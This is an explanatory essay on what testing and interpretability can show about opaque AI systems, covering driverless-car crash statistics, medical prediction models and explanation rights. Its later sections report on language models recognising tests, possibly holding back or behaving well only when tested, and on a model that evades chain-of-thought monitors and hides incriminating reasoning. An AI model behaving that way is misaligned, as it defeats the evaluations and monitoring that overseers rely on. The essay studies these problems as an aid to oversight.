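Ten years later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has nearly reached the lower figure. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total has risen quickly from 170.7 million at the end of 2025, the figure given in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

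In 2025, Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, published the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, which covers 56.7 million of those miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports a headline figure of 85% fewer suspected serious injuries.

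A more independent study, not yet peer-reviewed, came out in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Driverless car companies must report even trivial bumps, while ordinary drivers often report nothing. To account for this difference, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard. According to Carrier Management (2026), 64 of those crashes involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

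The table compares this result with Waymo's own figures. The human rates come from the same cities. The intervals treat those rates as exact, so they reflect only the uncertainty in the Waymo crash counts (64, about 183, and 3). The two IIHS rates come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

| Type of crash | Miles driven by Waymo | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
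| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police-reportable (IIHS) | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 76%) |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3 million | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

Chance can't explain differences this large, but the true uncertainty is wider than the intervals. For instance, Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injuries would be about 74%. The last row counts only three crashes and leaves out those for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report in time, so a few more would matter.

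Insurance claims provide a separate check because they depend on who was liable for a crash as well as who was involved. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers did. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their data, but *Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's record, describes one from September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by an oncoming car, which drove off. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate since 2014 at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would be expected to cause three or four deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven.

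If there had been no deaths, the upper bound for Waymo would be 3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, at the bottom of the human range. With one death, the bound rises to about 1.7, above that range. So Waymo's cars may be much safer than human drivers in this respect, but the data on deaths alone are not yet enough to establish it. If the true rate were half the human one, it would take about a billion miles, with around six deaths, before the upper bound fell below the human rate. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo would get there in under four years.

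The comparison with the national rate is also crude, because that rate includes motorways and country roads, where Waymo did little or none of the driving behind these figures. Waymo's much better record on serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but that still means inferring one outcome from another, and the heart drugs in the CAST trial show the risk of doing so too quickly.

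All these miles also came after deployment. Waymo relies on a "safety case" to decide whether a new version of its software is ready. This is a documented argument based on the system's design and on tests done before release. Waymo uses the crash record only later, to check that argument.

### The reference-class problem

Teoh and colleagues estimate a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes for Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in injury crashes there.

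The two figures cover different crashes and years, and they also use different human driving for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used all roads in the urban area except motorways. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in the dense parts. The results also vary by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, on a small sample.

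Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, and John Venn described it in 1866. Every case belongs to many classes, and the failure rate may differ between them. A journey can be a Waymo journey, a Waymo journey in San Francisco, and a Waymo journey in San Francisco on a wet night. Similarly, Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to let the car drive needs a comparison with drivers like her, but Waymo says the mileage data for that are hard to get.

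Narrow classes contain few cases, so following the natural advice to use the narrowest one that fits can make the estimate imprecise. If only 20 of the 600 cancers in the scan reader's test are of a rare type, and the program finds 18 of them, the detection rate is again 90% but the interval runs from 68% to 99%. Dividing the patients further by age and scanner would leave some classes with one person or none.

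More data can ease this trade-off, but someone still has to decide where to stop dividing it by judging which differences are likely to affect the result. A tester can reasonably ignore the day of the week a patient was scanned but not the make of scanner, because people know something about how scanners produce images. Even a purely statistical case for trusting an opaque system therefore depends on some knowledge of causes, though that knowledge may be about scanners and tumours rather than the program.

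### What a mechanism can replace

Knowing how a system works can also reduce the amount of testing it needs, by ruling out whole kinds of failure. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An engineer who knows that the circuit repeats one simple step for each pair of digits can prove that the design is right for every input, and then only has to test whether the factory built it correctly.

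The same can work for one part of an opaque system. Suppose a neural network chooses a patient's dose of a drug, and a separate device, simple enough to inspect and test easily, blocks anything above 10 milligrams. Nobody has to understand the network to know that it can't give 50 milligrams as long as the device works. But the device can't stop the network from giving 8 milligrams to someone who needs 2.

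A rough calculation shows how much such knowledge can be worth. Return to the 3,000 test cases without a mix-up, and suppose the engineers are 90% sure that mix-ups are impossible, because the software copies the patient's number from the file and never changes it. There is a 10% chance that they are wrong and that mix-ups happen at some unknown rate p. After the clean test, the expected rate of mix-ups is

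0.1 × p × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰]

If p is large, the test would almost certainly have revealed it, and if p is tiny, it does little harm. The worst value is about one in 3,000, and even then the expected rate is only about one in 76,000. For the 100,000 people screened, that means one or two mix-ups on average, whereas the test alone could not rule out 100. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average and the second is an upper bound. Littlewood and others have since developed more careful methods of this kind.

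The gain depends entirely on the 90%, which did not come from testing. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide were probably at least that sure of their theory, but it was about what a drug would achieve in a living body, where countless other processes are going on. The engineers claim that a few lines of software can't do a particular thing, and a colleague can check this by reading the code. Knowledge of a mechanism can best replace testing when the claim is this modest and easy to check.

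Doboszewski and Elder would add that people have long trusted instruments such as microscopes without this kind of knowledge, because the instruments performed well. That is true, but an error rate of one in a thousand, which is acceptable in a microscope, would be disastrous in an aircraft's controls.

### Which error rates can testing establish?

By the rule of three, the number of trials grows in step with the safety claimed:

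| Claim | Failure-free trials needed | How a developer could get them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 1 failure in 100 | 300 | A few days of testing |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | A modest trial |
| At most 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | A very large trial, or monitored use |
| At most 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Mass use, usually over years |
| At most 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | Not feasible before use |

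The health service can measure how often the scan reader misses a cancer or raises a false alarm without examining how the program works. These are the error rates that matter most, and a test on a few hundred people with cancer and a few thousand healthy people is enough to establish them, provided that those people resemble the ones the service screens.

For failure rates between about one in 100,000 and one in 100 million, most of the evidence has to come from use. This is how Waymo learned its rate of serious injuries. A company can reasonably do this if it starts small and counts failures carefully, and if the early failures are few and bearable. This approach is much harder to defend when a single failure could do irreversible harm.

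A clean test record supports very little of what people would like to conclude from it. Aviation regulators accept flight software largely on the basis of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it, because no test could show that it is safe enough. The makers of a large neural network usually have no comparable account of what it cannot do. Their tests can't support a claim that it will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours.

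## When does a good test record mislead, and would understanding help?

Even a rate that testing can establish, such as the scan reader's 90% detection rate, describes only the cases in the test. The system may have relied on a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in the test data for a reason that won't hold in use. The patients may differ from those in the test, or the developer may have changed the software since. Some recent language models can also distinguish tests from real use fairly often. More tests of the same kind don't always reveal these problems, but some knowledge of the mechanism might.

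### Why asthma looked safe

The network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk came from a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one set of patients, a network scored 0.86 for discrimination, the chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived (guessing would score 0.5). Logistic regression, an older method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient, scored 0.77.

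Researchers found the asthma pattern using a less accurate program whose output was a set of rules. One rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients, which was true only as long as hospitals kept giving asthma patients intensive care.

An ordinary test couldn't have exposed this weakness. Researchers usually test a model on patients they held back from training, and here those patients had gone to the same hospitals and received the same care as the rest. The asthma rule gave good predictions for them too, and a network that treated asthma as dangerous would probably have scored slightly worse.

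The team assumed that the network had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they decided not to use it on real patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also get extra care and so look safer than they are. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern but was easy to correct.

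Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors returned to the problem with a model that was both readable and accurate. They used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The model turns each fact into a risk score, and adds the scores together with a few more for pairs of facts:

total score = constant + Σ f(one fact) + Σ f(two facts together)

Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at. The model had 46 graphs for single facts and ten for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. A doctor can remove the asthma pattern by flattening just one graph. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, the model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best opaque method in the comparison.

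The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, possibly because those patients also got care sooner. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-writing program had produced no such rules, but the team had been right to worry about faults they hadn't identified.

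Finding the errors in a readable model still takes knowledge of the subject. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but they might have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible. Another of the graphs shows a lower risk for patients with no recorded blood urea level. This makes sense if doctors order the test mainly for people who look ill, but if a hospital started testing everyone, the pattern would disappear and the predictions could get worse.

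### A sepsis alarm that came too late

A change like that is called a distribution shift. The best-known example in medicine is a program for predicting sepsis, although distribution shift was only part of the problem.

Epic, whose software many US hospitals use for medical records, released its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

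In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity (the share of real cases it caught) was 33%. Its discrimination (how well it ranked stays with sepsis above those without) was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

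Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert.

The drop may partly reflect how each team measured performance, as well as differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored alerts that came after doctors had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had answered a question of little use to patients. Results from other hospitals suggest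 that the setting also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version found discrimination from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

A follow-up study of 77,000 adults at Michigan found a shortcut too. As the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes it, the researchers measured discrimination at different points in a patient's stay:

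| Predictions included | Discrimination |
| --- | --- |
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

The model predicted sepsis well once doctors had begun to suspect it, but hardly better than chance before that. The researchers think it was picking up the doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered.

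These results are now partly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The new version's discrimination was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also did well when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most alerts were still false, and the study didn't test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

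The alert threshold that worked also varied from place to place. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set it at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

Knowing what went into Epic's original sepsis model and what it was supposed to predict would have been more useful than a full account of its calculations. The model was a form of logistic regression, which is relatively readable, but outsiders couldn't inspect it because Epic kept it private. The company replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that its customers' administrators could see the formula and the inputs. Those inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor reading the list could have asked how a model that relied on patients already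 getting antibiotics would give an early warning. Epic's second version combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read, but it performed better at every site. The improvement came from correcting the way Epic had set up the problem and from adjusting the model to each hospital's patients.

### When the software changes

The usual response to distribution shift is to adjust or retrain the model, but this creates a problem that Hatherley calls update opacity. It occurs when experts cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from the previous version for the same input.

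Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms into an AI model and gets a diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same information for a second patient, alike in every relevant respect, and gets a different diagnosis. The newer answer may not be better, because extra training data can make a model less accurate, overall or for some group of patients. Even training on the same data in a different order can change the result. If two hospitals retrain their copies separately, a doctor who works at both could get conflicting answers on the same day. This could happen at hospitals that adjust Epic's second version to their own patients.

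Updates also disrupt users' sense of when to trust a system, which they learn by working with it for a while. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which the combined performance of people and machine fell sharply after an update, then recovered as people adjusted. In a hospital, patients would receive worse care until staff adjusted.

Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring this disruption with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose an update raises the number of cancers the scan reader finds from 540 to 552 out of 600, or from 90% to 92%. If the new version finds 510 of the original 540 and 42 that the old one missed, its compatibility score for cancers is 510 ÷ 540, or 94%. It finds more cancers overall but misses 30 that the old version found, perhaps of a kind that radiologists had stopped checking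 for carefully.

Hatherley considers testing essential but doesn't think it solves the problem, because what counts is how well the doctor and the system work together. But testing can do more than this suggests. The hospital can run both versions on the same stored scans to identify those 30 cancers and see what they have in common. If most of them are in dense breast tissue, it can warn the radiologists without knowing why the program changed. An explanation of the change would help predict which other scans are affected, but the usual tools don't provide one. A heatmap, for example, explains only the version that produced it.

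Hatherley gives two reasons for holding software to this standard, even though human experts also change their minds and medical committees revise their guidelines. A colleague can answer questions about why her advice has changed, and an automated system can affect millions of decisions at once. The second reason is probably stronger, because doctors do not always give the real reasons for their advice, but one doctor's change of mind does not alter decisions in hundreds of hospitals overnight.

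### Systems that can tell a test from real use

A stored scan given to the scan reader looks much like one taken today, but the text given to a language model often contains clues about where it came from. For example, an artificially neat problem or an implausible company name may suggest a test.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability, but not the tendency to act on it. The researchers asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). The models' discrimination scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study scored highest among that company's models.

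Researchers first noticed evaluation awareness in what models wrote while working. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that remarks showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Li and colleagues.

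By 2026 it was clear that a model's unprompted remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so only 2.3% of the time. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's system card for the model (the safety report that accompanies it) as acknowledging that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use even when it does not say so. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's card, reports that remarks about testing became more common again in Opus 4.8, although one measure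 showed the opposite.

Evaluation awareness doesn't make every test worthless. It weakens some inferences from tests to use much more than others:

| What testers see | What they would normally conclude | What they can conclude if the model recognises tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It completes a dangerous task | It is able to do it | The same, unless it found the answer by cheating |
| It fails at a dangerous task | It is probably unable to do it | Much less, because it may have held back |
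| It behaves well | It will probably behave well in use | Much less, because it may behave well only in tests |
| It behaves badly | It will probably behave badly in use | Somewhat less, because it may have noticed that nothing real was at stake |

The inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in use matters most for deployment, and it weakens if the model can recognise tests. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. Suppose, as a worst case, that the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 300 tests then give any information about its behaviour in use, so the bound rises to about one in 100. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no bound on its failure rate in use.

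The real loss is probably smaller. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and they treat the results as an upper limit on what the models would recognise unprompted. A model that recognises a test may also behave no differently. But there is some evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Several groups have found internal signals linked to evaluation awareness, and strengthening or suppressing those signals changed the models' safety-related behaviour.

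Realistic tests help, and OpenAI has built some from real conversations by removing the model's last reply and having another model write a new one. But Li and colleagues found that even replacing the last nine messages left detectable traces of the original model. It would also help to look inside the model to see whether it is treating the conversation as a test.

### Readable models or better tests?

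Two well-known papers, both critical of attempts to explain opaque systems after the fact, come to different conclusions about what to do instead.

Cynthia Rudin, who prefers readable models for high-stakes decisions, argued in 2019 that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong about some cases. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would either be just as complicated or make the original model unnecessary. She also showed that heatmaps can be uninformative. For one photograph of a husky, the heatmap meant to explain why a network labeled it a husky looked almost the same as the one meant to explain why it might be a flute.

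Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of individual outputs give doctors false hope. A heatmap may highlight part of a lung, but it doesn't show which feature of that part the network used. The doctor has to guess, and tends to assume it was the one she would have looked for. The three want hospitals and regulators to rely instead on thorough testing in many settings.

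Later evidence supports much of the criticism. Hatherley cites one study in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures even for untrained networks, and another in which people sometimes did worse with an opaque system when it came with explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) reports a proof that some widely used methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves.

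Ghassemi's remedy would have worked for Epic's first model, which was fairly readable and still failed an outside test. It would have worked less well for the pneumonia network. Other hospitals probably sent people with asthma to intensive care too, so the network would probably have passed tests there as well. A trial that let it decide whom to admit could have revealed the fault, but possibly only after patients had died. Rudin's remedy fits that case much better. It is harder to apply to scans or ordinary text, because a single pixel or word means little and nobody has a readable model that can do everything a large language model does.

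Oh defends explanations as a source of ideas to test. A 2018 study of chest X-rays by John Zech and colleagues shows how this can work. They trained networks to detect pneumonia, and heatmaps highlighted the corners of the images, where technicians place metal markers. This suggested that the networks might be recognising the hospital, and pneumonia was far more common in one hospital system's patients than in another's. Zech's team then trained a network to identify the hospital system, and it was right more than 99% of the time. The heatmaps alone proved little, but they led the researchers to a test they might not otherwise have thought of.

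### What people can read inside large models

The tools for looking inside language models have improved, but researchers can still answer only narrow questions with them. One of the simplest is a linear probe, a small program trained to predict some property of a prompt from the numbers recorded inside a model as it reads the prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models studied, a probe could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The experiments that strengthen or suppress internal signals test whether it does.

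Researchers also try to trace a calculation through the model. In 2025 Anthropic researchers followed Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren learn to do. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

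Some limits may also remain even with better tools. Oh cites mathematical results showing that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful takes an impractical amount of computation. This makes a complete account of a large model unlikely, but a deployer often needs the answer to only one question, such as whether a model treats a safety test as real.

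Companies have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many recent models write out before they answer. These steps are easier to read than a model's internal workings, and people or other programs can check them for signs of trouble. The checks work only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported a setback.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its new model GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it evaded OpenAI's monitors. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

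According to the overview, however, most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Overall, its tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

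Both findings can be true, because a model may behave better and also be better able to hide bad behaviour. But the second finding makes the first harder to verify. If the reviewers relied partly on the written reasoning, a model that reveals less there would be flagged less often even if it behaved the same way. Evaluation awareness also makes good test results weaker evidence. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

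The next models may be even harder to monitor. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about Astra's "looped" design, which passes data through the same layers several times. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until models do most of their reasoning in a form people can't read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

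### When partial understanding is worth requiring

Some checks take so little effort that a deployer has little excuse for skipping them. A doctor can read a list of a model's inputs in an afternoon, and doing so would have raised doubts about Epic's first model. Where the data are facts such as age and blood pressure, a team can train a readable model on the same records and look for patterns like the asthma rule, even if it plans to use a different model.

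Engineers could check whether the scan reader recognises which hospital a scan came from. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it relies on clues about the hospital, and that this would cut its detection rate from 90% to 72% at a new hospital. Among 600 people with cancer, it would then miss 108 more. A check that reliably found the fault would therefore let engineers prevent about five missed cancers on average (5% of 108), and might take one engineer a week. The benefit would be smaller if the new hospital's own tests would have caught the fault before anyone was harmed.

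Other checks are expensive, and whether to require them depends on what tests can show. The health service can count the 60 cancers the scan reader misses without knowing why it misses them. Finding out exactly why might take years, and the money would probably do more good if spent on another trial. But more tests of the same kind add little when a language model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. If the possible harm is serious, a deployer should ask for evidence from inside the model, even when that evidence is expensive and incomplete.

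Evidence from inside a model also needs testing, since the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide also had a mechanism to explain why the drugs should work. Researchers train "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a hidden aim or habit, so that other teams can test whether their tools for reading models find it. A developer who offers an internal check as grounds for deployment should be able to report how many of these planted faults the check found and how often it flagged models that had none.

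## What are people owed when an opaque system helps decide about them?

A deployer may have good evidence that a system works and still owe something to the people it evaluates. Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an opaque program. Of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, the officers refused 150, and the program refuses 90. A woman applies for a loan to repair her roof, and the program turns her down. The bank can tell her that the program was more likely than an officer to give her a correct answer, but it can't tell her why the program refused her.

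She might doubt the figures. The health service can follow up the people its scan reader clears and count the cancers it missed, but a bank doesn't normally find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To learn that, it would have to lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses. Even if the bank has done this and the figure of 90 is right, some philosophers think she still has a complaint.

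### Knowing the rules

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the complaint against opaque systems on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People who live under an institution's rules need to be able to influence those rules, plan their lives around them, and get mistakes corrected. They can't do any of this if they don't know what the rules are. She limits the argument to institutions that people can't reasonably avoid and in which some people hold power over others. A bank qualifies if people need credit to carry out their plans.

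Vredenburgh's examples show how helpless people can be without an explanation. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to help decide which schoolteachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain its results. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. She points out that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to do with a score of "red". They would have needed to know what the employers thought the test measured and why the employers thought it mattered for the job.

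She asks institutions to state their rule in general terms, give the main reasons for it, and say what people can usually do to satisfy it, rather than provide a record of the calculation. An Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments shows how useful this can be. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six therefore appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when they were out of work and properly claiming benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could see why their debt notices were wrong, even without an explanation of their own case.

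The argument works well for the loan. If the bank says it refuses people whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, because they default more often, the applicant can pay off a credit card and try again. She can also point out that the bank has counted one debt twice, or campaign against the rule. The program's lower error rate gives her none of these options.

A parole refusal is more serious, but an explanation may give the prisoner less to act on, because he can't change his age or his past offences. He can still check the facts. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that a New York parole board had refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers on his form, but he couldn't show how much it had affected the score because the company kept the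 weights secret. Disclosing the weights would have let him show this, but it would not have been enough if the program had been a neural network whose makers couldn't trace the effect either.

For systems like that, Vredenburgh would let institutions explain decisions with a simpler set of rules that approximates the program, and would give people free access to experts who can help them use the explanation. The simpler rules will be wrong about some applicants, and a misleading explanation can be worse than none. She accepts rough explanations more readily when an institution is handing out benefits. When it imposes serious harms or withholds something people are entitled to, she would rule out an opaque procedure that keeps them from learning how to comply. Her conclusion is therefore stricter for parole than for most job applications. Credit is a harder case, but she notes that US law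 treats it like an entitlement and requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every refusal.

*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of particular bureaucratic decisions. Vredenburgh herself admits that an explanation is useless without a way to appeal, and that an institution can sometimes do more good by reducing people's need for explanations. If a dozen lenders use different criteria, for instance, an applicant has less need to know exactly why one of them refused.

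### Duties of consideration

David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl made a different argument in *Philosophical Studies* in 2023. They hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties are partly epistemic, concerning how a decision-maker handles evidence about a person, and partly practical. An opaque system can lead a decision-maker to violate them. They consider this a weighty reason against using the system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

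Suppose the bank's program has found that people who fill in the form in capital letters default more often, and that it would have approved the woman with the leaking roof if she hadn't used them. An officer reading her file could ask whether capital letters are relevant in her case, but nobody at the bank can question the program's use of them because nobody knows they affected the decision.

The bank could meet one of these demands and fail the other. If it understood its program perfectly but told applicants nothing, it could consider each of them properly and still leave them unable to plan or object. If it published a rough guide to its lending rules, applicants could plan better, but staff might still not know what decided a particular case.

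The argument from consideration has a weakness that Vredenburgh's doesn't. If consideration means giving the relevant facts their proper weight, the applicant may have received more of it from the program, which takes more facts about her into account than an officer would and makes fewer mistakes with them. The bank can also do some of the considering in advance by choosing inputs carefully and testing whether details like capital letters change the decision. That is probably enough for a small loan, but it seems too little for parole, where a board that keeps someone in prison ought to ask whether the evidence fits that particular person.

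### When both sides want the same result

Both arguments are much weaker against the program that reads scans. Nothing a woman does in the week of her screening will make a tumour appear or vanish, so she has no rule to follow that would change the result. She and the health service both want a correct verdict, and if the program flags her, a tissue sample can show whether it was right. The bank, by contrast, loses a lot of money if a loan applicant defaults but only some interest if it wrongly refuses her, so it has a reason to be stricter than she would like.

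Patients and the health service don't always agree about how suspicious a scan must look before the program flags it. Suppose a lower threshold would find 15 more cancers and cause 3,000 more false alarms. The service might reject it because of the cost, while some patients would gladly accept the extra worry. But people choose the threshold, and they can explain their choice without knowing how the program scores a scan.

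The same complaint applies if a similar program decides who gets treatment. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, imagine a hospital telling a patient that she is not eligible for chemotherapy, that nobody can say exactly why, and that the algorithm is rarely wrong. The program may have assessed only whether chemotherapy would prolong her life, and not whether it would make her remaining time more bearable. The low error rate doesn't help her, because it depends on what the developers counted as an error.

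### A justification instead of a view of the workings

Muralidharan and colleagues think this patient's doctors owe her a justification, which means good reasons for the decision itself. The program's track record isn't enough, because it doesn't show why the decision is right for her. But a justification doesn't require transparency, so she needn't see inside the program and her doctors needn't know how it reached its answer.

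Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a second program could help find those reasons. Similar software already exists for identifying birds. After one part labels a photograph as a western grebe, another points to the long white neck, yellow beak and red eyes that distinguish it from a Laysan albatross. If a medical version could give only nonsensical reasons for a recommendation, the doctor would have some warning that the recommendation was wrong. They concede that this test would sometimes reject good advice, because medical knowledge has gaps, as the case of lithium shows.

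Seeing how a system works can also leave a complaint unresolved. The loan applicant might obtain the program's complete formula and learn that her postcode lowered her score, but she still would not know whether people in that area default more often, or whether it is fair to hold that against her.

However, a justification that doesn't match how the program works can hide unfairness. Suppose a bank tells one man it refused him a loan because his credit score is below 700, but lends to a similar man with a score of 670. Some banks reasonably require 700 and others 660, so each decision looks fine by itself. People who prefer justification to transparency answer that an auditor can find the inconsistency by comparing the reasons given in many cases. That is a good answer, but it makes the audit essential, because the rejected man sees only his own letter.

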